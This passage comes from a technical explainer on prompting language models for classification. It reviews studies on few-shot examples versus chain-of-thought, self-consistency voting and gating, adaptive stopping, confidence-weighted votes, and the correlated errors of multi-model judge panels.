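Going from 8 to 512 examples raised the random forest's score by 18.6 points, but raised that of o3-mini, a reasoning model, by only 1.8. The examples contained useful information, but o3-mini made little use of it. It even fell 12 points behind nearest neighbours, which only looks up similar rows. Language models can recognise that two complaints about a lost card are similar, but they seem to be much worse at judging the similarity of two rows of unlabelled numbers. The test may also understate what o3-mini and GPT-5 mini can do, because they had to give up to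 50 labels per prompt.

In MachineLearningLM, further training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.1% to 75.3% with the same 512 examples in the prompt, which shows that the limit is not inherent in language models.

### Which models benefit?

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models yes/no questions about rules that allow exceptions. For example, given "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", can we defeasibly infer that Tweety flies? The answer is yes, even though penguins exist, because a defeasible conclusion is one that is reasonable unless we learn something that overturns it. The table gives accuracy with no examples and the change in points from adding either examples or a chain of thought. The group averages are calculated from the individual results.

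| Model | No examples | With examples | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | −6.8 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0 | −0.7 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2 | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 51.2 | +28.7 | +2.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8 | +25.1 | +5.5 |
| Average of 18 models above 75% | 87.5 | +1.6 | −11.1 |
| Average of 10 models below 60% | 41.8 | +14.6 | +9.2 |

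Examples helped the weaker models far more, partly because a model that starts at 96% can gain at most 4 points. But examples can also lower accuracy. Claude 3 Opus lost 6.8 points, and Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 86.9%, lost 10.3. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that examples add noise for models that already understand the task.

The weaker models' gain from reasoning is misleading because it comes entirely from two Code Llama models that had scored far below chance. The other eight lost a point on average. The stronger models also did worse with reasoning. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the incorrect reasoning of three models, they found chains that treated "Birds fly" as "All birds fly" or demanded a strict proof. The models were applying the wrong standard, so reasoning more carefully wouldn't lead them to the right label. An example can show which standard applies, although the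 study didn't test examples and reasoning together.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but current models can still gain a great deal from examples when a task is unfamiliar. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), fruit names stood for points on a graph, and the model had to choose from a list the fruit two steps to the right. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples and no reasoning, and the study reports that stronger models benefited substantially.

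### Do examples still help a model that reasons?

On mathematics, the gain from examples mostly does not survive step-by-step reasoning. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared worked examples with a bare instruction to reason step by step, using models such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. On GSM8K word problems, the instruction alone did best once the researchers scored the number that models put in a box as their answer. The examples had seemed to help at first because the scoring code took the last number in the output, and models without examples often kept writing after the box.

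The content of the examples had little effect on recent models' accuracy. Replacing half of the words with "XXX" usually left accuracy about the same, and solutions written by stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 brought little or no improvement over the zero-shot prompt. Older and very small models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, gained from worked examples, presumably because they could not produce the steps on their own.

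Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found larger losses on the same problems. The table gives accuracy for each type of prompt, using the best number of examples where there were any:

| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
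| Human-written examples | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions as examples | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, lost almost 10 points when its prompt included human-written solutions. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which examples show a model how to reason but also distract it by leading it to copy an unfamiliar style and format. The last row supports this explanation, because examples in the model's own style did little or no harm, and for Llama they worked better than every other prompt.

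Answer format mattered here too. With one human-written example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% when the scoring code required the dataset's answer format, and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number. With 16 examples, it scored 81.1% when the code required the dataset's format. The additional examples seemed to help Qwen mostly with formatting its answer.

These results may not carry over to labelling. A word problem contains everything needed to solve it, so an example can only demonstrate a method, and a model trained on mathematics may already have a better one. But the support ticket doesn't contain the company's rule, so even a model that reasons well has to get it from somewhere else, such as the examples in the prompt.

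*From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked examples made five reasoning models less accurate on competition mathematics and on GPQA Diamond. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, so examples can hurt even when the set of answers is fixed. The correct answer to a science question follows from the science, so there is no labeling convention for the model to learn from examples.

Examples have helped reasoning models when the labels depend on a convention. In the sentiment tests above, examples raised the average five-label score by 6.4 points even with thinking on. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), models had to decide how concepts were linked. With 300 examples, every model exceeded the human F1 score of 0.68, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking reached 0.97. Human annotators understood the concepts well enough, so the large gap between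 their score and the models' suggests that the models were learning how the reference labels treat doubtful cases.

*Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) tested models that read a patient's history and estimated the probability of disease. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Reasoning without examples averaged 0.563, barely above direct answering at 0.552, while five examples with reasoning raised the average to 0.648.

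Without examples, Qwen3-8B never gave a probability above 0.35, so it would have missed every patient at a threshold of 0.5. With examples, its estimates reached 0.85, though it still identified only three patients at the 0.5 threshold. It also mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of cases, up from 13%. A change of scale alone would not change how the model ranked patients, so the higher ROC-AUC means that the examples also improved its ranking.

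But long examples can interfere with reasoning. In one setting of *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer retrieved examples, to keep the prompt within its original length, brought accuracy back to about 68%. Short labelled tickets are less likely to cause this problem than long worked solutions.

### Can voting replace good examples?

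Wang and colleagues tested voting on GSM8K with flawed examples and with none. To make the flawed ones, they replaced the numbers in each worked solution with random ones but kept the correct final answer, which produced lines like "7 + 6 = 5 cars". Next to their results with normal examples, the scores are:

| Model | Examples | One chain | 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA-137B | correct | 17.1 | 27.7 |
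| LaMDA-137B | flawed | 14.9 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-540B | eight | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| PaLM-540B | none | 43.0 | 69.2 |

Imperfect examples lowered accuracy by 2.2 points with one chain and by 4.3 points with 40 votes, so voting raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss from the flaws. Wang and colleagues conclude that voting makes up for imperfect examples, but they compare 40 votes with imperfect examples, at 23.4%, to one chain with correct examples, which scored well below that at 17.1%.

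Voting replaced part of the benefit of good examples, which added 13.5 points to a single chain from PaLM-540B but only 5.2 points to the vote. Some of that benefit probably came from making the model's reasoning more reliable, which a vote can also do by overriding occasional mistakes.

A vote is less likely to correct for wrong labels in a classifier's examples. The flawed solutions still ended in the right answer, and their random numbers didn't bias the model towards any particular mistake. If the developer had mislabelled the old support ticket "billing", the same misleading example would affect every sample, and the vote would make the error more consistent.

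### Why the best prompt can change as votes are added

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, compared eight prompting strategies as the number of samples grew. They used six models from 2024 and six benchmarks, three in mathematics and three in multiple-choice science. More elaborate prompts, such as those that break a question into smaller ones, often did best with a single sample. With more samples, the prompt "Let's think step by step" overtook them in about 80% of the results.

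As votes were added, accuracy usually approached a slightly higher limit with the simple prompt than with the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the limit was 88.2% with the simple prompt and 87.6% with smaller questions. For GPT-4o-mini, the limits for these two prompts differed by 0.1 points.

The spread of wrong answers also matters. On one GSM8K question, a prompt that first asks for the underlying principles gave the correct answer a probability of 0.64 and a single wrong answer 0.35. The simple prompt gave the correct answer only 0.60 but split the rest evenly between two wrong answers. The chance of a correct result changed as follows:

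| Votes | Principles first | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |

With two labels, this reversal can't happen on a single input, because there is only one wrong answer. The prompt more likely to produce a correct sample is also more likely to produce a correct majority, at any odd number of votes. The ranking over a whole dataset can still change, since the prompts may be reliable on different inputs.

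Liu and colleagues also give a quick way to predict the result of a vote from a few dozen samples. If the correct answer has probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and the most common wrong answer has *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,(p_1-p_2)}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of votes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Using 40 samples per question from Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the prediction was within 1% of the true accuracy for ten or more votes. It also identified the best prompt at every number of votes they checked. On this dataset that was the principles-first prompt from 20 votes on, an exception to the general trend.

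The formula is less suitable for a two-label classifier because, like the threshold that Li and colleagues derived, it treats the two vote counts as independent. For *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.7 and nine votes, it predicts 97% accuracy, but the exact figure is 90%. A developer would also need a labelled test set to use the formula.

None of the eight strategies included labelled examples. In the closest one, the model made up similar problems and solved them first. This strategy usually did worst, with a limit of 81.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. A model can't invent an example of a company rule it has never seen, so this result is little evidence about real examples.

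The same arithmetic can favour real examples even when they seem to lower accuracy. Suppose that 30 of 100 support tickets depend on the company's rule. Without examples, the model has a 0.3 chance of classifying each of these correctly and a 0.9 chance on each of the other 70. Examples give it the rule, but the longer prompt makes it less reliable on the other tickets, so its chance is 0.7 on every ticket.

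| Votes | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 74.5% | 78.4% |
| 9 | 72.9% | 90.1% |
| Limit | 70% | 100% |

A developer who compared the two prompts with one sample per ticket would drop the examples, and then find that voting hardly helped.

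## Why does voting sometimes lower accuracy, and can that be predicted?

Voting lowers accuracy on an input when the model's most common answer is wrong. On a hard science test, this happened on most questions for two small models, though their average accuracy still rose. The model's samples only weakly predict which inputs voting will hurt. They are much better at predicting when more votes won't change the result, and stopping at that point saves compute.

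### Losses on most questions, a gain on average

In August 2026, Bahuguna tested voting on all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, each with four options. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, two models with no thinking mode, answered every question 64 times at temperature 0.7. Bahuguna used 47 of the questions to form predictions, registered the predictions, and then tested them on the other 151. Bahuguna counted voting as harmful on a question if a 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than one random sample.

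| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Average accuracy can rise despite losses on most questions because the losses are small. If a sample is right 15% of the time and a wrong option leads, voting can cost at most 15 points. If the right answer leads with 50%, voting can add 50. Here is an invented set of 100 questions:

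| Questions | One sample | Many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15% | 0% |
| 25 | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |
| All 100 | 36.5% | 40% |

The real results show the same pattern. If each question used the better of one sample and 64 votes, accuracy would be 46.2% for Qwen and 41.0% for Llama. For Qwen, the gains from voting therefore added 12.0 points to average accuracy, and the losses subtracted 9.3. Questions where voting lowered Qwen's accuracy lost about 16 points on average, and those where it raised accuracy gained at least 28. For Llama, the average loss was about 15 points and the average gain about 40.

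The rates of harm are high mostly because the models' accuracy is low. Qwen's vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and voting lowers accuracy on every such question except the few that the model never gets right. Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

On the 151 held-out questions, Qwen's average accuracy was 31.8% with either one sample or 64 votes, while Llama's rose from 25.2% to 30.5%. Qwen's overall gain from voting therefore came from the 47 easier questions that Bahuguna had used to form the predictions.

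### Could a developer vote only where it helps?

If someone who knew the answers picked the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, accuracy would reach 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single sample. These ceilings are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to pick the number of votes and to score the result. After checks on separate samples, Bahuguna estimates the reachable gains at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

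Bahuguna then tried two rules, or gates, that do not require knowing the answers:

- The agreement gate draws eight samples. If at least six agree, it returns their answer, and otherwise it votes over 64.
- The entropy gate draws four samples and measures how uncertain the model was about each token it wrote. If the average is low, it returns the most common of the four answers, and otherwise it votes over 64.

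The agreement gate scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, a tenth of a point below always voting. It used about 40 and 46 samples per question, so it saved roughly a third of the compute but did not raise accuracy. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried for this gate did meaningfully better. On the held-out questions, the entropy gate also matched 64 votes almost exactly.

The design of the gates explains part of this. When a wrong answer is the most common, votes over eight samples and over 64 both tend to select it. The perfect choice does better mainly by taking a single sample, which is sometimes right by luck, but neither gate can take a single sample.

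A better gate would still have to recognise when the leading answer was wrong, and agreement was a poor guide:

| Share of samples giving the leading answer | Qwen: leading answer right | Llama: leading answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

The bottom row covers 59 questions for Qwen and 35 for Llama, so the percentages are imprecise. But a developer who trusted the models' most consistent answers would have been wrong nearly half the time with Qwen and more than two thirds of the time with Llama.

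Bahuguna predicted that the agreement gate would capture at most 10% of the possible improvement over always voting. The estimates of 0.8% and −1.6% were consistent with this, but the uncertainty ranged from about −90% to about +70%, so the test could not rule out a useful gate.

### What the corrections changed

Bahuguna has revised the paper twice. In the first version, Bahuguna attributed both gates' failures to the model's confidence not tracking correctness, but withdrew that explanation in the second. The entropy gate had averaged uncertainty over about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer, so it measured how predictable the prose was. Bahuguna now leaves the agreement gate's failure unexplained.

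The second version also measured confidence at the answer, as the gap in log-probability between the chosen letter and the next most likely one. Even in samples whose answer differed from the majority's, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as likely as the next. Qwen's reasoning had almost completely determined the letter before Qwen wrote it.

This gap was slightly informative when Bahuguna compared samples from different questions. It exceeded a high threshold for 82% of correct samples and 76% of wrong ones. Correct and wrong samples for the same question showed no detectable difference. A confidence score can therefore help distinguish easy questions from hard ones without showing which of several conflicting answers is correct.

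The third version withdrew three results about a method for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples, because those results changed with the random seed. It also adjusted the ceilings slightly. The share of questions on which voting lowered accuracy was the same in every version.

### When does agreement mean the answer is right?

Larger models can also agree on wrong answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models. The models answered each question 50 times. Ding measured the rank correlation between the leading answer's vote share and whether that answer was right (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ordering). The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers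 from 0 to 999.

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its consistent answers were among the least reliable. On GPQA Diamond, it gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of them. On the same questions, GPT-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. Asking GPT-4.1-mini for a chain of thought lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. The other prompts did not ask for reasoning, so some of the agreement may have come from repeating a direct answer.

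In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much wrong answers would agree if the model had a fixed preference among the answers to each question and drew every sample independently. This accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in Ding's GPQA data, and 59% to 78% on AIME. For five newer open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B, it accounted for nearly all the agreement on both tests. Wrong votes therefore seem to accumulate the same way right ones do, through repeated draws from a lopsided distribution. The calculation doesn't explain why the model prefers the wrong option.

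*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found the same problem in frontier models answering financial questions. The models answered several altered versions of each question, and 60% of wrong answers had a consistency score of at least 0.8. Agreement can still be useful when most answers are right. These models were right about 90% of the time, so about 6% of questions got a consistent wrong answer. If most right answers were also consistent, keeping only consistent answers would lower the error rate from about 10% to about 7%.

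Results on other tasks are mixed. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that higher agreement went with higher accuracy on MATH and TriviaQA. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared agreement with the model's stated confidence in automated grading, which is closer to everyday labelling. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy was 38% larger for agreement, which also required five times as much compute.

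### Gates for very small models

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a gate could use the greedy answer alone to determine when to vote. The study ran Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B on 200 problems from each of GSM8K and MATH-500, at normal precision and compressed to 4 bits. A five-sample vote corrected a wrong greedy answer on 4% to 12.5% of problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. Voting lowered the compressed Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 12.5% to 9.5%.

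A perfect gate would vote only on problems where the vote corrects the greedy answer. It would reach 109% to 174% of the accuracy of always voting, with 23% to 30% of the compute. The practical gates used signals such as the model's average confidence while writing the greedy answer and the length of the problem. The accuracies below average the two problem sets, and compute is in generation passes per problem, with always voting at 5:

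| Model | Greedy | Always vote | Practical gate | Perfect gate | Passes, practical gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.5 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 1.56 |
| Qwen, 4-bit | 16.5 | 17.0 | 16.8 | 24.8 | 1.03 |
| Gemma | 30.0 | 36.3 | 35.8 | 40.0 | 3.21 |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 12.5 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 18.5 | 2.68 |

The practical gates skipped 45% to 99% of the votes, but they did not beat voting on every problem. Yang and colleagues set the thresholds to save compute, skipping as many votes as possible while keeping 98% of the accuracy. They chose the thresholds on the same problems they used for scoring. The true share of accuracy retained could be as low as 76% to 86%, depending on the model.

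For the compressed Qwen model, the gate almost never triggered voting, and greedy decoding alone would have done about as well. The Gemma gates are more useful because they kept most of a real gain from voting while using 36% to 46% less compute.

A perfect gate's accuracy also depends partly on luck. Suppose two independent answers are each right half the time. Picking the better one with hindsight gives a right answer 75% of the time, but no rule could predict which one to pick. Luck of this kind probably explains some of the accuracy gap between the practical and perfect gates.

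Many of the harmful votes were close to random. In 80% to 90% of them, the winning answer came from no more than two of the five samples, because the rest were scattered across other numbers. An answer can't win that way when there are only two labels, because one label always gets at least three of the five samples. In 42% to 67% of the harmful votes, the right answer was among the five samples but lost.

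### Stopping once the result is settled

Adaptive stopping draws votes one at a time and ends when the leader looks safe. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced the standard rule. After each sample, it takes the vote counts of the two leading labels, *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub>, and calculates the probability that the leader would stay ahead of its rival if sampling continued indefinitely:

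$$P(\theta > 0.5) = \frac{\int_{0.5}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}{\int_{0}^{1} \theta^{v_1}(1-\theta)^{v_2}\,d\theta}$$

Here *θ* is the leading label's long-run share of the votes for those two labels, and the formula treats every share as equally likely before the first vote. Sampling stops when the probability passes 0.95 or the number of votes reaches a cap, which was 40 in most of their tests.

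The five reasoning paths for the phone review gave negative, positive, negative, positive, negative. If the next five all end in "negative", the rule proceeds like this:

| Vote | Label | Negative–positive | Probability that the leader stays ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 1–0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | positive | 1–1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | negative | 2–1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | positive | 2–2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | negative | 3–2 | 0.66 |
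| 6 | negative | 4–2 | 0.77 |
| 7 | negative | 5–2 | 0.86 |
| 8 | negative | 6–2 | 0.91 |
| 9 | negative | 7–2 | 0.95 (0.945) |
| 10 | negative | 8–2 | 0.97, stop |

On a clearer review, four identical votes would be enough to stop sampling, since they give a probability of 0.97. But the rule estimates only which label the model favours. If the model is wrong on a review 80% of the time, there is a 41% chance that the first four votes all give the wrong label and sampling stops. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

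They tested it on 17 datasets with three models from 2023 or earlier. On average it needed 3.3 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. Three of the datasets had two labels:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, 40 votes | Accuracy, adaptive | Average votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.1 | 67.9 | 11.8 |
| StrategyQA | Vicuna-13B | 65.8 | 65.8 | 16.3 |
| Boolean expressions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.2 | 92.8 | 5.0 |
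| Boolean expressions | Vicuna-13B | 79.2 | 78.4 | 16.2 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.7 | 65.2 | 8.8 |
| Snarks (sarcasm) | Vicuna-13B | 73.2 | 73.6 | 23.2 |

These savings are measured against 40 votes. A developer who had planned on five would save at most one vote per input with this rule. With two labels, a simpler option is to stop as soon as one label has three votes. This never changes the result of a five-sample vote, and if each sample is right 90% of the time, it takes 3.3 votes on average.

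Adaptive stopping can also raise accuracy if the developer uses the saved votes on inputs where the vote is still close. On GSM8K, Aggarwal and colleagues' method averaged 10 samples per problem and was about 3% more accurate than taking exactly 10 samples for every problem. The gain comes from approaching the accuracy limit of voting sooner, and the limit itself doesn't change.

The extra votes may add little accuracy anyway. Gui and colleagues calculated that going from 9 to 17 votes on SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, raised accuracy by only 0.19 to 0.56 points for four recent model configurations.

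Drawing votes one at a time makes the user wait longer, and the system may have to process the prompt again for each sample. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) avoids some of this delay and repeated processing by drawing samples in small batches that share one prompt, and stopping when all the samples in a batch agree. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer rules that also use token probabilities, assess the quality of the reasoning, or share one budget across many inputs.

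Other methods save compute within the reasoning paths. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) distinguishes stopping rules, which reduce the number of samples, from its own method, which cuts paths short. *Slim-SC*, by Hong, Guo and colleagues, drops paths whose reasoning closely resembles another's, and reports equal or higher accuracy than ordinary voting on three mathematics datasets. Dropping similar paths saves compute, but it could also take votes away from the most common line of reasoning, so it might change which label wins.

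### Giving confident answers more weight

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, did raise accuracy with the same number of samples, by letting some count more than others. After each reasoning path, they prompted the model to rate its answer as 0 or 1, and used the probability of "1" as the path's score, *c<sub>i</sub>*. The path's vote then has the weight

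$$w_i = \frac{\exp(c_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(c_j/T)}$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. A high *T* makes the weights nearly equal, as in an ordinary vote, while a very low *T* leaves the decision to the path with the highest score. Suppose three paths for the phone review end in "positive" with weights of 0.15 each, and two end in "negative" with 0.30 and 0.25. "Negative" wins by 0.55 to 0.45, although it has fewer votes.

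Across nine open-weight models and four benchmarks, ten weighted votes were 1.1% more accurate in relative terms than ten ordinary ones, equivalent to a rise from 70.0% to 70.8%. Ordinary voting needed an average of 18.6 samples to match that accuracy, so Taubenfeld and colleagues report that weighting needs 46% fewer samples. This reduction looks much larger than the accuracy gain because accuracy rises so slowly after ten votes that even a fraction of a point takes many more samples. Weighting still had a 0.9% advantage at 30 votes, so it seems to have changed the winning answer on some questions as well as finding it sooner.

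With two labels, we can calculate how much the weights have to help. Let *r* be the average weight of a correct path on an input divided by the average weight of a wrong one. With many votes, the correct label wins if

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

Equal weights give the usual threshold of one half. If correct paths get 1.2 times the weight of wrong ones, the threshold falls to 0.45, and at 1.5 times it falls to 0.40. But if the wrong paths get more weight on some input, the threshold rises above one half, and weighting can turn a correct vote into a wrong one.

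The scores were only moderately good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were compared, the right one scored higher 62.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found that the best-calibrated type of score was the least useful for weighting. It closely matched average accuracy across questions, but was higher for the right answer in only 52.2% of such pairs.

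This seems to conflict with Bahuguna's finding that confidence did not separate right from wrong answers to the same question, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Bahuguna used the probability of the answer letter, which was close to 1 whether or not the answer was right, while Taubenfeld and colleagues had the model assess the finished reasoning. Taubenfeld and colleagues also used different benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and mixed reasoning tasks. Ding tried the same type of self-assessment with GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA Diamond questions. The score's rank correlation with correctness was 0.19, compared with 0.31 for agreement, a difference well within the uncertainty. But Ding compared scores across different questions, so the test doesn't show whether the score can pick the right answer from several conflicting answers to the same question.

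A weighted vote can also choose an answer that most samples reject. Neither of Bahuguna's gates can do this, because they only change the number of equal votes. So the two results are compatible, and agreement is a poor guide to when voting will hurt even though a second look at each path provides a little new information.

### From exam questions to ordinary labels

GPQA's wrong options are deliberately plausible, and the models in Bahuguna's study answered about a third or fewer of the questions correctly. Many text classifiers are far more accurate. If voting over many samples gives the right label for 95% of film reviews, it can have hurt accuracy on at most about 5% of them.

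The difficulty of spotting cases where voting lowers accuracy is more likely to carry over. A sentiment classifier that consistently misclassifies ironic text, or a ticket classifier that lacks the company's rule, will produce large majorities for the wrong label. Adaptive stopping would end sampling early in these cases, and an agreement gate would accept the wrong labels.

Confidence weighting may help less on such tasks than on exam questions. When two human evaluators read reasoning paths from Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the flaws most associated with low scores were unfinished calculations and results that matched none of the options. Reasoning that misreads a review usually has neither flaw. The method also needs access to token probabilities and some labelled data to choose *T*.

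A developer with labelled data can measure the harm directly by sampling several answers for each input and comparing the vote with the greedy answer. This shows how many wrong answers voting corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong, whereas the change in average accuracy reflects only the difference between the two. But with 200 inputs and changes on only a few percent of them, each count would include only a handful of cases.

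## Do more varied voters help more than repeated votes from one model?

Voting over repeated samples from one model can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes, but another model, or the same model with a different prompt, might not make that mistake. A panel of different models is usually more accurate than its average member but seldom beats its best member by much, because models tend to get the same inputs wrong. When a task has many possible labels, varied votes can also come from the labels that the same model gives to similar inputs.

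### How shared mistakes limit a vote

Suppose three classifiers each mislabel 20 of 100 reviews, and each repeats its own mistakes every time it is run. Voting over repeated samples from any one of them leaves accuracy at 80%. A majority vote among the three is right on all 100 reviews if no two classifiers mislabel the same review, but stays at 80% if all three mislabel the same 20.

A vote among three fails when at least two members are wrong, so its accuracy depends only on how often they are wrong together. An exact formula follows from one that Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses to compare votes with their best member:

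$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - 3D + 2F$$

Here *D* is the share of inputs that both members of a pair get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and *F* is the share that all three members get wrong. For the reviews, *D* and *F* are both 0 in the first case and both 0.2 in the second.

### Different prompts

The simplest way to vary the voters is to change the prompt. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried this on LaMDA-137B, a Google model. They took one greedy answer from each of 40 orderings of the same examples, or from each of three hand-written sets of examples, and compared these votes with 40 sampled paths from one prompt. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions:

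| Dataset | One chain | 3 prompt sets | 40 example orders | 40 sampled paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-challenge | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 59.8 |
| ARC-easy | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.9 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 17.1 | 18.6 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

On ARC-challenge, voting across three prompt sets added 1.9 points of accuracy, while voting across repeated samples added 4.7. The comparison is uneven because three prompt sets supply only three votes, but voting across 40 prompt orderings did no better than the three sets.

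Wang and colleagues also combined sampling with varied prompts, testing PaLM-540B on GSM8K. Voting over greedy answers from 40 different prompts gave 58.9% accuracy, while voting over 40 sampled paths from one prompt gave 74.4%. Sampling each path from a different prompt gave 75.4%, and sampling each with a different example order gave 73.8%. Nearly all the useful variation therefore came from sampling. Example order can change a model's answers, but greedy decoding probably often followed much the same reasoning when the examples were reordered.

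Newer models show a similar limit on a harder task, predicting the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that judges that differed in prompt or model agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real outcomes.

### Nine models, about two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is the most detailed test of varied models on a classification task. Its panel had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each gave a one-word answer at temperature 0.

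Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened between two events. Each item has labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors and averaged it over all pairs. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r*, the average of their errors is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times as variable as it would be if they were independent. Dividing *k* by this factor gives the Kish effective number of votes:

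$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Nine judges count as nine votes when their correlation *r* is 0, and as one vote when *r* is 1. On MNLI, *r* was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
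| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Panel accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

For the last row, Kohli simulated judges who voted independently but confused the labels as often as the real judges did. The simulation used separate confusion rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The real panel fell short of this prediction by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. The panel's unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time.

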